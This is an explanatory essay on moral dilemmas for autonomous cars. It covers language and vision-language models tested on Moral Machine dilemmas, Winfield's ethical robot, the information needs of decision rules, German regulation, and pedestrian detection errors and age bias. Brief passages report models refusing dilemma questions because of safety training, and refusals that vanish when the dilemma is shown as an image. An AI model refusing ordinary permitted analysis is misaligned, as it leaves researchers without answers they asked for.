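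The survey by Bonnefon and colleagues comparing drivers with algorithms gives only partial support. Its 376 participants considered a human driver or an algorithm that could sacrifice itself or its passengers to save pedestrians. They rated the morality of the sacrifice about the same in both cases, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of human drivers, but average support was below the midpoint for both. The other study measured expectations and blame, whereas this one measured approval of the sacrifice and of a law requiring it. In both, the experimenters described the situation, so participants didn't have to consider whether the robot might have miscounted the people.

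### Language models and the Moral Machine

By 2025, several research teams had put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models by describing each one in words and asking which group the car should spare. They analysed the answers in the same way as the choices of the website's visitors, and measured how far the models' preferences were from people's. One team tested models on trolley problems in multiple languages.

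*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether larger models agree more with people. An earlier study by the same team had suggested they do, but covered only a few models. The new analysis found that agreement improves with size according to a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor changes the measure by about the same proportion each time. The trend remained after the researchers accounted for model family and reasoning capabilities.

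LaCroix's objection to survey-based scores applies here too. A model that matched the choices of the Moral Machine's visitors perfectly would also reproduce their preference for saving executives over homeless people. But when given a slider, most of those visitors said that status should not count. Matching their choices more closely might therefore move a model further from what they say they want.

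A model's agreement with people also depends on the role it is given and how it was trained. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) examines the effect of the persona a model has to adopt. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) makes a more lasting change by fine-tuning language models to follow particular preferences. It then tests them on car dilemmas adapted from Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys and compares their answers with people's.

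In early trials, the models in that study often refused to answer because of their safety training. A chatbot can refuse to choose between a passenger and ten pedestrians without affecting anyone, but a moving car would need a fallback if its model refused, just as it would if its rule permitted no action.

Himmelreich's tests of OpenAI models showed that the wording of the prompt can also change the answers. If a model's choice changes when the prompt is reworded but the number of people on the track stays the same, it is hard to say which decision rule, if any, the model is following. In all of these tests, the prompt states the facts of the dilemma.

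### The same dilemma as a picture

Some models accept images as well as text, so researchers can show them the scene. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built a program that generates moral dilemmas and draws each one in the style of a simple computer game. They used it to test six models on 84,240 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash, LLaMA-3.2-90B, LLaVA-v1.6-34B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

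Each model received the dilemmas in three forms. In text mode, it read a short written description. In image mode, it received a picture containing both the scene and the written dilemma. In caption mode, it first described the picture and copied out its text, then made its decision from those words alone. The caption includes much of the detail that the scene adds to the short description, so that detail cannot fully explain why a model chooses differently in caption mode and image mode.

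One part of the experiment varied only the number of lives at stake, from killing ten people to save one to killing one to save ten. In text mode, most models became more likely to act as the number saved rose relative to the number killed. LLaMA-3.2-90B, for example, went from a 10% chance of acting in the worst case to 60% in the best. Results in caption mode were similar. In image mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B's chance of acting stayed between 30% and 35% regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B differed even more between modes, acting about 10% of the time in text mode and nearly always in image mode, even when acting would kill more people than it saved.

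The distinction behind double effect also weakened. Yang and colleagues measured how a model's odds of acting changed when the harm was a means to saving others instead of a side effect. For LLaMA-3.2-90B, the log-odds changed by −0.42 in text mode, −0.24 in caption mode and +0.06 in image mode. Making the victim a means therefore reduced the odds of acting by about a third in text mode but raised them by about 6% in image mode. GPT-4o-mini showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

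The results on personal features are harder to interpret. When the two groups were the same size and differed in one feature, such as age, the models had clear preferences in text mode that almost disappeared in image mode. But in another set of trolley cases that varied several features together, these features seemed to matter more in images. For the smaller Qwen model, they accounted for 58% of the influence on its decisions in caption mode and 95% in image mode, while the influence of the number of people fell from about 22% to under 5%.

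Yang and colleagues suggest this happens because the models respond more to combinations of features in a picture than to any single one. The percentages are also shares of a total, so if the number of lives loses its influence, the share for personal features goes up even if those features matter no more than before.

Why the choices change is still uncertain. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate safety training on text, so it may not carry over to images. Gemini-2.5-flash fits this idea in one respect, since it often refused to answer in text and caption modes but almost never in image mode. Yang and colleagues also compare the models' behaviour to fast, intuitive thinking in humans, but the experiment measured choices and cannot show that anything similar happens inside a model.

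Image mode also did not really test perception, because the picture included the written dilemma and a model could read how many people were at risk without counting them. Yang and colleagues checked that all six models could copy the text almost perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that a model can make a different choice when it gets the same facts in a different form. To test whether a model can find the facts, researchers would have to leave out the text and record the model's count separately from its choice. Without a separate count, they could not tell a model that miscounted from one that counted correctly but did not use the number.

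The effect varied by model. Gemini-2.5-flash was more consistent across the three forms when weighing numbers, and the larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one. All six models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may handle images differently. Still, a developer who has tested a model's moral choices only in text has little reason to assume it will make the same choices from a camera image.

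### Robots and a hole in the floor

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave the dilemma to small wheeled robots in a physical arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. Part of the solid floor counted as a hole. One robot, A, had to reach a goal without entering the hole. Another, H, stood in for a human and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect.

A chose its actions with a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself, H and the arena. Every half second, the software simulated about 30 possible next actions, each for 10 seconds into the future, and rated the danger to both robots from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Winfield and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simpler case in which the robot has only four possible actions and the other party is a human walking towards the hole:

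| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under Winfield and colleagues' decision rule, the robot first compares how dangerous each action is for the human. If the danger to the human is the same for every action, the robot picks whatever is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, risking a low-speed collision with the human but keeping her out of the hole. Minimising the total danger would give the same answer, since that action adds up to 8 and the others to at least 10. The two rules would differ if saving the human meant certain destruction for the robot, with a danger of 10 to the robot and 4 to the human. The robot would then stand still if it minimised the total,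 but would still sacrifice itself under Winfield and colleagues' rule.

When A had only itself to protect, it avoided the hole in every run. When H was also in the arena, A left its route in every run, drove towards H and came close enough for H's own obstacle avoidance to turn H away from the hole. A then went on to its goal.

Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in for a human, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two in 16, both in 3, and neither in 14. In the failed run that the paper describes in detail, the software did not favour either robot, and A tried to go to both and reached neither in time.

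The successes came largely from chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at the same moment, so the software sometimes detected danger to either H or H2 first, and A went to help that one. If enough time was left, A could then save the other. Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a preference for H or H2 but chose not to, because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than an engineer's convenience.

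In this case almost any tie-break would have been better than none. When a decision rule ties in a trolley story, both options have a definite result and a coin toss will settle the choice. But because the other robots were moving, A had to choose again every half second, and failing to commit to one robot could mean losing both. A car that repeatedly switches between braking and swerving could have the same problem.

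Winfield (2014) wrote on his blog that robot A appears to follow Asimov's first and third laws, but he called it only "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept the description. He later noted in an interview with the electronics magazine Elektor that the robots cannot choose whether to behave ethically, because their behaviour is hard-wired.

A got the other robots' positions and directions from an external Vicon motion-tracking system, which located each robot, including A, by the reflective spheres on a small "hat" it wore. The researchers had programmed the location of the hole in advance, so A could not have responded if the hole had moved. The only onboard sensors A used were infrared ones for avoiding nearby obstacles. A's software also assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at constant speed. This was not quite true, but a new position every half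 second corrected the error as the two robots approached each other.

The robots therefore carried out most of the steps a car would need. A predicted where H was going, evaluated its options and acted, but the laboratory did nearly all of the sensing. In the same Elektor interview, Winfield said that taking the work further would probably require "all sorts of advances in sensing".

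## The information each rule needs

Without a laboratory's tracking system, a car on a public road has to work out the facts for itself, and which facts it needs depends partly on its decision rule. The computer scientist Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, gave an early list of the abilities a robot could use to judge actions by their consequences:

1. describing the situation in the world
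2. generating possible actions
3. predicting the situation that would result from each action
4. evaluating how good or desirable a situation is

Gips called only the last of these the ethical component, though he admitted that predicting the effects of an action is extremely difficult. For the evaluation, he gave a general formula:

goodness of a situation = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is how well one person fares, and each w is how much that person counts. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everybody else 0, and someone concerned with justice can give more weight to people who are worse off. Minimising expected harm fits the formula if every weight is 1 and each p is the negative of the risk to that person.

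Gips saw "a tremendous problem of measurement" here, because it is unclear how anyone could predict happiness in a form that can be added up across people. A car designer can avoid some of this problem by scoring injuries instead, but someone still has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death. Gips thought duty-based moral theories offered a programmer more hope. They avoid adding up happiness, but a machine that follows them needs other facts.

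### Seven rules and eight inputs

The table compares the information a machine needs to apply each of seven decision rules. Five are the rules described earlier, though the first now uses harm instead of deaths. "Weighted harm" gives more weight to some people's risks than to others', as a car would if its designer copied the Moral Machine visitors' preference for the young. "Spare the uninvolved" rules out any action that hits an uninvolved person if another action would hit only people who helped create the danger. It simplifies a rule in the German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by experts whom the federal transport minister appointed.

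| Input | Least harm | Never kill | Double effect | Ordered duties | Maximin | Weighted harm | Spare the uninvolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of people | Yes | No | Yes | No | Tie-break only | Yes | No |
| Collision probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
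| What happens if nothing is done | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whether a harm is a means or a side effect | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Who created the danger | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Personal features | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

To apply any of the rules, a robot needs to know its available actions, the probability that each will cause a collision, and the harm that would result. Even the ban on killing requires probabilities. Trolley problems stipulate whether someone is on the track, but on the road, overtaking a cyclist might carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing her. If the ban covered every chance above zero, the car could never drive. The programmer therefore has to choose the probability at which an action counts as killing, because the ban doesn't specify one.

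A car that follows the ban or the ordered duties mostly doesn't need a headcount, but it does need to identify which action counts as doing nothing and predict its consequences. A car that follows double effect needs the headcount, this prediction, and a causal model to separate means from side effects. Gips's hope for duty-based rules is therefore only partly met.

### What a sensor can show

None of the eight inputs is something a sensor measures directly. Software has to infer most of them from camera images, measured distances and speeds, and the car's own steering angle:

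- The available actions depend on the free space around the car and the grip of its tyres, which changes with rain and ice.
- The number of people, and features such as their age, come from patterns in camera images and lidar points.
- The collision probability depends on where everyone is now and where they will go next.
- The harm depends on how fast the car is going when it hits somebody and on what protects that person.

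Whether a harm is a means depends on the car's own plan. The software can determine this with a but-for test like HERA's if its causal model is right.

Sensors can detect little or no evidence of other facts. A camera can film a pedestrian leaning forward at the kerb, but the car can only estimate from her posture whether she intends to cross. A camera also cannot show whether a passenger has consented to be sacrificed, so the passenger would have to tell the car before the journey.

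In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), the legal expert Bryant Walker Smith asks how a car is supposed to determine what another driver will do next, or exactly how many passengers are in the vehicle beside it. Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* notes that driverless cars will not have information on whether other vehicles are empty. If a car must hit either a van or a hatchback, one might hold one person and the other five, and the car would have no way to detect which.

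Working out who created the danger is harder still, because it requires knowledge of past events and a judgment about responsibility. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road because a delivery van is blocking the pavement. The car can detect the pedestrian and the van, but it can't determine from sensor readings whether the pedestrian, the van's driver or the car's passenger created the danger.

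Machine ethics researchers have often set aside the question of how a robot would get the facts its rules need. According to *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a number of proposed systems assume that the robot already has high-level facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. HERA and ACORDA both make this assumption. The paper argues that the kind of ethical reasoning these systems do is necessary but does not guarantee correct behaviour.

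### When the right choice cannot be recognised

A dilemma can be hard because no option is good, or because the agent lacks the facts to pick the good one. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) altered the trolley problem to separate these two difficulties. They say the ordinary version has no absolutely right choice. They then constructed cases where one choice is clearly better but the agent cannot tell which.

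In one of these cases, the trolley is heading safely for an abandoned track. From a distance, you see a notorious villain at the switch, ready to send it towards some workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. Unknown to you, she is changing her mind and will let the trolley pass, so shooting would injure her needlessly. In another case, she pulls the lever, but the switch is too rusty to move. You shouldn't shoot in either case, but you have no way of knowing that.

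In both cases, you don't know what will happen if you do nothing. Better sensing would help with the rust, since somebody could have inspected the switch beforehand, but no inspection can reveal a decision the villain has not made yet. A car can have either problem. Ice further along the road is like the rust, and a pedestrian who has not decided whether to cross is like the villain.

Shooting might still be right, given what you knew. Englert and colleagues call a choice right if it leads to the better outcome, whereas someone who judges decisions by the evidence available at the time would call the shot justified but unlucky. An engineer can only design a car to meet the evidence-based standard, because the car cannot act on facts it does not have.

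Englert and colleagues also describe a case in which the robot has all the information. The villain, who seems to have reformed, builds a computerised control for the switch and hands over its complete source code. The robot must keep her in custody if the code could ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and release her if it could not. Everything is deterministic, but no program can make this decision correctly for every possible piece of code.

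The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program A could always answer this question. A programmer could then write a program B that takes another program as input and uses A to check whether that program would stop if it ran on its own code. If A answers yes, B loops forever, and if A answers no, B stops. When B runs on its own code, it therefore stops only if A answered that it wouldn't. A's answer is wrong, so no program can always be right about halting.

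The villain's promise that her code always runs quickly does not help. By trying one input after another, the robot would eventually expose malicious code, but if the code were harmless, the testing would never end and an innocent engineer would stay in custody.

Englert and colleagues concede that this situation is artificial. A real control unit also has limited memory, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, though it could take far too long. The rusty switch example is more relevant to cars, because a car on the road is far more likely to be missing a physical fact than to be checking source code.

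### Better perception or simpler rules

*Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)* (2020) argues that the ethical debate about self-driving cars should move from trolley cases to machine perception, classification, data privacy and human-machine interaction. It bases this on current and emerging technology instead of the Moral Machine's premise, and considers different ethical questions for each phase of the technology's arrival.

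If the software classifies a person as a plastic bag, she is missing from the expected-harm sum, and no rule for weighing lives will protect her. Classification also involves moral choices, such as how probable it must be that a shape is a person before the software treats it as one. But even a car with perfect sensors would need a decision rule, just as Thomson's bystander has all the facts and still has to choose.

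Designers could also use rules that require less information. In his Robohub article, Walker Smith suggests weighting general rules such as slowing down, avoiding people, avoiding obstacles and staying in lane. He accepts that this would sometimes fail, but thinks it would bring automation's larger benefits sooner.

The German Ethics Commission made a similar compromise. It wrote in 2017 that cars did not yet have the information to assess an accident's consequences reliably. Its seventh rule requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Its members realised that damage to property can also hurt people, for instance if a road tanker spills oil or a city loses its electricity. They kept the simple rule anyway, because it was technically feasible and would do the most to reduce accidents in most cases.

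### Facts by radio

A car can supplement its own sensors with information from other vehicles and roadside transmitters, and with data on the weather and road surface from central servers. The Ethics Commission gives the example of a traffic jam that ends just over the brow of a hill, where the approaching car's cameras cannot detect it. bidt, a Bavarian research institute that studies digitalisation, considers real-time exchange between vehicles decisive for safely introducing autonomous cars.

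A car that counts its own occupants, perhaps from its seat-belt sensors, could broadcast the number by radio to everyone nearby. However, if cars began to steer away from fuller vehicles, owners would have a reason to broadcast five occupants when there was only one. The receiving car would need some way to judge whether to trust the message. The Ethics Commission recommends that transmitted data come with statements of confidence about its delay and integrity, which would help against faults but less against deliberate false reports. Pedestrians, who have the least protection, do not normally send such messages, so radio adds the least information about them.

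Sharing this information also reduces privacy. The Ethics Commission considers a fully connected and centrally controlled road system ethically questionable unless total surveillance of road users and manipulation of vehicle control can be safely ruled out. It wants vehicle keepers and users to decide whether to pass on their data. But it suggests that the law could allow automated driving only in cars that exchange data about their condition, provided the data are sufficiently pseudonymised.

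Passers-by are in a weaker position because they cannot switch off somebody else's cameras. The Ethics Commission says only that any consent required from them needs a lawful procedure. Jannusch, David-Spickermann and colleagues write in *An exploration of 720-degree observation in level 3 and 4 vehicle automation* that surveillance increases significantly both inside and outside the car as automation advances. Krontiris (2020) cites earlier research in which people felt overwhelming discomfort at the idea of automated vehicles tracking and identifying them.

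The decision rule affects how much of this data a car would need. Under maximin, it would need only people's positions, movements and chances of survival. Weighted harm would also require everyone's age or status, and the most reliable way to obtain those would be to identify each person.

### Inputs that designers may not use

In an unavoidable accident, the Ethics Commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. A designer therefore may not vary the weights in Gips's formula according to who people are. This makes weighted harm unacceptable, however accurately a car can estimate ages.

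German law contains a similar prohibition. In 2021, parliament added provisions on autonomous driving to the Road Traffic Act, including Section 1e. bidt cites the Act and the earlier ethical guidelines as prohibiting decisions based on personal characteristics.

An independent expert group advised the European Commission in 2020. Jones Day's *European Commission Expert Group Issues Connected and Automated Vehicle Privacy Recommendations* (2021) describes the group's report, which makes 20 recommendations based on principles in the EU treaties. They cover safety, privacy and fairness, and the group paid particular attention to vulnerable people. Unlike the German Act, the recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

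To protect vulnerable road users, a car must distinguish a cyclist from someone inside a car. That distinction depends on how people are travelling, which is not among the Ethics Commission's examples of personal features. Age is more difficult because a frail 80-year-old is more likely to die than a fit adult hit at the same speed, so an accurate estimate of harm depends on her age and physical constitution. The ninth rule appears to prohibit distinguishing people by these features, but software that ignores them underestimates the danger to her and protects her less.

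The prohibition applies only when an accident is unavoidable, so a car can still consider age in ordinary driving. For example, it can use age to predict movement and slow down because a child might run into the road.

The Ethics Commission also limits how a car may use the number of people at risk. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several. Yet in the same rule it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Commission distinguishes the two because a programmer working in advance does not know who will be hurt. If the programming lowers everyone's risk equally, it was in the interest of all road users beforehand, including those it later harms. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which reduces the overall risk although it will harm a few unknown people.

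It is difficult to see how a car could distinguish between these in a crash, since software that minimises injuries will sometimes hit one person because the alternative is to hit two. The Ethics Commission could not agree on every case in which several lives are already in immediate danger, and it called for further study.

The ninth rule excludes inputs, but it also requires a car to determine who is involved in creating traffic risks, because those people must not sacrifice people who are not. A passenger who chose to travel by car is presumably involved, but the rule does not specify whether a pedestrian who steps into the lane is too.

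### One or two people in the lane

The rest of the discussion of sensing uses one example, and all of its numbers are invented. The ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. Its sensors detect something 16.5 metres ahead in its lane that may be one person or two people close together. There is also one person at the roadside. The car has two options:

- brake in its lane, towards the one or two people
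- brake and swerve, towards the person at the roadside

Some rules depend on how many people are in the lane. If a car minimises expected harm, a second person at equal risk doubles the expected harm of braking in lane, which could make swerving the better option. Under maximin, the second person makes no difference unless there is a tie, because the lowest chance of survival in the lane stays the same.

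The number of people in the lane also makes no difference under the ban on killing, provided that the programmer has classified braking in lane as doing nothing, because the car then stays in its lane. Under double effect, an injury to the person at the roadside would be a side effect, since swerving would spare the people in the lane even if the roadside were empty. The car would still have to compare the harm with the good, so it would need to know how many people are in the lane.

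The car has to estimate how many people are in the lane. From its sensor data, it can form a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states of its surroundings. Here, the belief includes a probability that there is one person in the lane and a probability that there are two. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that autonomous cars will most likely use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state is not fully visible, and that this does not fit the trolley problem's assumptions.

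The software has to estimate these probabilities from images and lidar points before it can work out which option a rule selects. More sensor data could improve these estimates, but at 15 metres per second, the car travels 1.5 of the 16.5 metres for each tenth of a second it waits before braking.

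## Detecting, counting and classifying people

To count the people in its lane, the ego vehicle has to turn camera images and laser echoes into a list of objects. Its software does this in several steps, and each step can miss a person (a false negative), count one person twice, or add a person who is not there (a false positive).

### From sensor readings to a list of people

A person may be missing from the raw readings because something blocks the sensor's view of her, which is called occlusion. She may also be too far away to produce many readings. Suppose a lidar sends out beams 0.2 degrees apart. At 16.5 metres the beams land about 6 centimetres apart, so one sweep across a person half a metre wide gives eight or nine points. At 100 metres they land 35 centimetres apart, and the same sweep gives one or two. The readings can also include images of people who are not on the road, such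 as a face on a bus advertisement or a reflection in a shop window.

A detector then searches the readings for people. Detectors are usually neural networks trained on images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. For a new image, the detector returns candidate boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a person only if the developers have calibrated the scores, by checking that about nine in ten boxes with this score contain someone. The detector undercounts people if it draws no box around someone, or a single box around two people. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), a proposal for detecting people in dense crowds, reports an example of the second error: in crowded photographs, a baseline network's response to neighbouring pedestrians tended to merge into one diffuse blob.

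Next, the software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses a woman half hidden by a parked car if her box scores 0.4, and counts a shop mannequin as a pedestrian if its box scores 0.6.

Detectors often draw several boxes around the same person, so the software also has to remove duplicates. The usual method keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Engineers measure the overlap by intersection over union, or IoU:

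IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

Deleting overlapping boxes can remove a real person from the count. Suppose one person stands partly behind another, and their boxes are equally tall, 60 pixels wide and offset sideways by 12 pixels. The boxes share a strip 48 pixels wide and together cover 72, so their IoU is 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes one box and counts one person instead of two. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026), a study of counting pedestrians in video, uses a limit of 0.7, which would keep both boxes. However, the higher limit would also keep two boxes with the same overlap around a single person, and the software would count that person twice.

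A car with several kinds of sensors has to combine their detections, a step engineers call fusion. The software must work out whether a camera box and a cluster of lidar points belong to the same person. If it matches them too strictly, a slight misalignment of the sensors makes it count one person as two, and if it matches them too loosely, it counts two people standing together as one.

Fusion also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera and the lidar each miss 20% of people and that their misses are unrelated. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the car misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of people. If the car requires both, it misses 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, but it avoids many false positives, such as a face on a poster, which the lidar detects only as a flat surface. In practice the misses are often related, because an obstacle such as a parked van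 blocks both sensors, so the either-sensor rule would miss more than 4%.

Finally, tracking links the detections over time. The software predicts where each known person will be in the next frame and matches the new boxes to these predictions. It can keep someone on the list for a few frames after her box disappears, which helps when she walks behind a lamp post. But it may swap two people's identities when they pass each other, and if someone is hidden for too long, it may add her again as a new person. Many trackers require several matching detections before accepting a new person, so that they don't react to brief false detections. At ten frames per second, a tracker that requires three detections accepts a person 0.2 seconds after the first one, and the car in the worked example travels 3 metres in that time.

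### Precision, recall and the threshold

Two numbers describe how often a detector makes each kind of error:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of detections that are real people, and recall is the share of real people that the detector finds. Many studies report the miss rate, which is 1 − recall. The table uses invented numbers to show how one detector might perform at three thresholds on test images containing 100 people.

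| Threshold | People detected | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 45 | 95% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 10 | 85% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 1 | 60% | 98% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 removes 44 false positives, but the detector then misses 35 people it had found at the lower threshold. False positives can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how much worse it is to hit someone than to brake unnecessarily, which testing the detector cannot determine.

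He and colleagues measured a similar trade-off at a later stage. Their software counts people who cross an imaginary line in the video, and it applies several checks before reporting a crossing. Removing the checks from one system lowered the precision of its reports from about 96% to 77%, but recovered only a few of the missed crossings by people who were mostly hidden. The system had lost most of those people before the checks, so making the checks more lenient could not recover their crossings.

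### Hidden people, crowds and darkness

Pedestrians can be hidden by objects such as parked cars, by other pedestrians, or by both. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes counting detectors' misses separately for each case. In the worked example, the second person may be partly behind the first. More cameras on the car would not help much, since they would all view the pair from nearly the same direction.

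The detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones on KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings. The paper also estimates each detected person's distance from a single camera image using two different cues, and treats a disagreement between them as a sign that the person is partly hidden. Given one heavily hidden pedestrian and one fully visible one, the resulting score ranks them correctly about 91% of the time. The score could warn a car that a pedestrian's bounding box is unreliable, but it can't help with the 27% the detector missed, because the method needs a bounding box.

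Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden and on the person's posture. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), hiding any of the joints tested, from the ankles to the shoulders, significantly raised the miss rate. A typical case is a pedestrian behind a parked car with only the head and upper body showing. The detectors were also more likely to miss people whose legs were together, as they often are when someone waits at a crossing. They missed more people in side view than in front or back view, and a pedestrian crossing the road is usually side-on to an approaching car.

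In crowds the losses can be much larger. He and colleagues tested three trackers that shared one detector, using video from fixed cameras. The trackers recovered 98–99% of the line crossings by people who were at least three-quarters visible, but only 39–47% of those by people who were less than a quarter visible. On two further recordings, they recovered 19–33% of the crossings by these mostly hidden people. A system that its developers had tuned on the same dataset did better, but still missed 22–37% of these crossings. These figures are not miss rates for a car's detector, because recording a crossing requires the software to follow someone from one side of the line to the other, which is harder than detecting a person.

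He and colleagues also ran one system with boxes from human annotators instead of the detector's. It recovered 173 of the 180 mostly hidden crossings, up from 99. So the tracking and counting rules worked for nearly all of these people when given accurate boxes.

At night, missed people seem to be a bigger problem than false detections. *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for mobile robots, includes a manual check of 300 frames, in which recall fell at night while precision stayed high. If the same is true of a car's detector, a lower detection threshold after dark might be worth the extra false alarms. Adding a thermal camera might also help, since it can detect a warm body without street lighting. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) combines thermal and ordinary video.

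Test scores can leave out the people who are hardest to detect. In the standard "Reasonable" setting, one of several that *Strip-Fusion* uses, researchers count only pedestrians who are more than 55 pixels tall and at most partially hidden. A detector could have a low miss rate in that setting and still miss most children who step out from behind a van.

### Whom the detectors miss

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed comparison between groups, testing eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Two annotators labelled pedestrians as adults or children and as men or women, considering only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. The US images already had labels for light and dark skin. A detection counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was above 50%.

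On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The next table gives the average miss rates by day and by night.

| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
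| Dark skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The detectors behind these averages differed widely. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. PRNet, designed for detecting pedestrians, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. Replacing PRNet with Faster R-CNN would greatly reduce misses in both groups, but children would then be five times as likely as adults to be missed, up from 1.4 times.

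Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels. Their data fit this explanation, since the boxes around children and around undetected people both tend to be small. But they did not compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size, so other causes are possible. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, and if the training images had a similar share of children, the detectors may have had few to learn from. Having only 591 labelled children also makes the night-time figure for children less certain than the others.

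For skin tone, the average gap was 0.4 percentage points and not statistically significant. But three of the four general detectors missed people with light skin significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. These results come from one US dataset. The gender gap was almost zero by day, but at night six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men.

All eight detectors are now several years old, and newer ones may miss fewer people. The results still matter because software that never estimates anyone's age can miss children more often than adults. Ignoring age, which Bigman and Gray saw as an advantage of machines, therefore may not make a car treat people equally. To find out whether software misses children more often, a developer has to collect age labels that the car itself would not use.

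### Reading age at driving distance

Detecting a child is easier than knowing that she is a child, and a rule that gives more weight to the young would need both. For an ordinary camera, a person's height in the image is roughly:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

In an image from a hypothetical camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1-metre child is about 61 pixels tall at 16.5 metres, and a 1.75-metre adult is about 106. Beyond 20 metres, the child is shorter than the 50 pixels that Li and colleagues required for labelling. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 20 metres in 1.3 seconds. Without a distance measurement, height in the image also can't distinguish a child from an adult, because a 1-metre child at 10 metres and a 1.75-metre adult at 17.5 metres are both 100 pixels tall.

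Automatic emergency braking may need to detect children who appear much smaller than this. *Descriptor* (2026), which documents a dataset of driving images, calculates detection thresholds of 16.5 and 23.3 pixels, depending on the sensor, for a child about 100 centimetres tall. In that dataset and a comparable one, more than 35% of the annotated people are at most 29 pixels tall.

At close range, humans can sort pedestrians into children and adults fairly reliably. Li and colleagues' two annotators agreed almost perfectly, though they used only two categories and the people were clearly visible. Software has more trouble. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on 10,000 captioned pictures, and the best one recognised 75.3% of those that showed a child. These were general pictures, including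 fictional characters and partly visible bodies, so the result is only a rough guide to performance on the road.

Developers also lack labelled images. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project on traffic lights that adapt to slower pedestrians, needed images labelled as showing children, elderly people and wheelchair users. It found these labels in only one public dataset, and widely used collections of driving video lacked them. A car may therefore be able to tell a nearby child from an adult, but there is little evidence that it could reliably identify the elderly people in the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

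### One person or two

In the worked example, one or two people are standing 16.5 metres ahead of the car. Suppose that there are two in 30% of such situations. This is the prior probability of two people, before the car uses the detector's current output. Suppose also that, in the developers' tests on labelled recordings, the detector showed two boxes 80% of the time when there were two people and 10% of the time when there was only one. Otherwise, it showed one box.

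Out of 1,000 such situations, 300 involve two people, and the detector shows two boxes in 240 of these. The other 700 involve one person, and the detector shows two boxes in 70. Two boxes therefore appear 310 times, and 240 of those times there really are two people. Bayes' theorem gives the same result directly:

P(two people | two boxes) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.77

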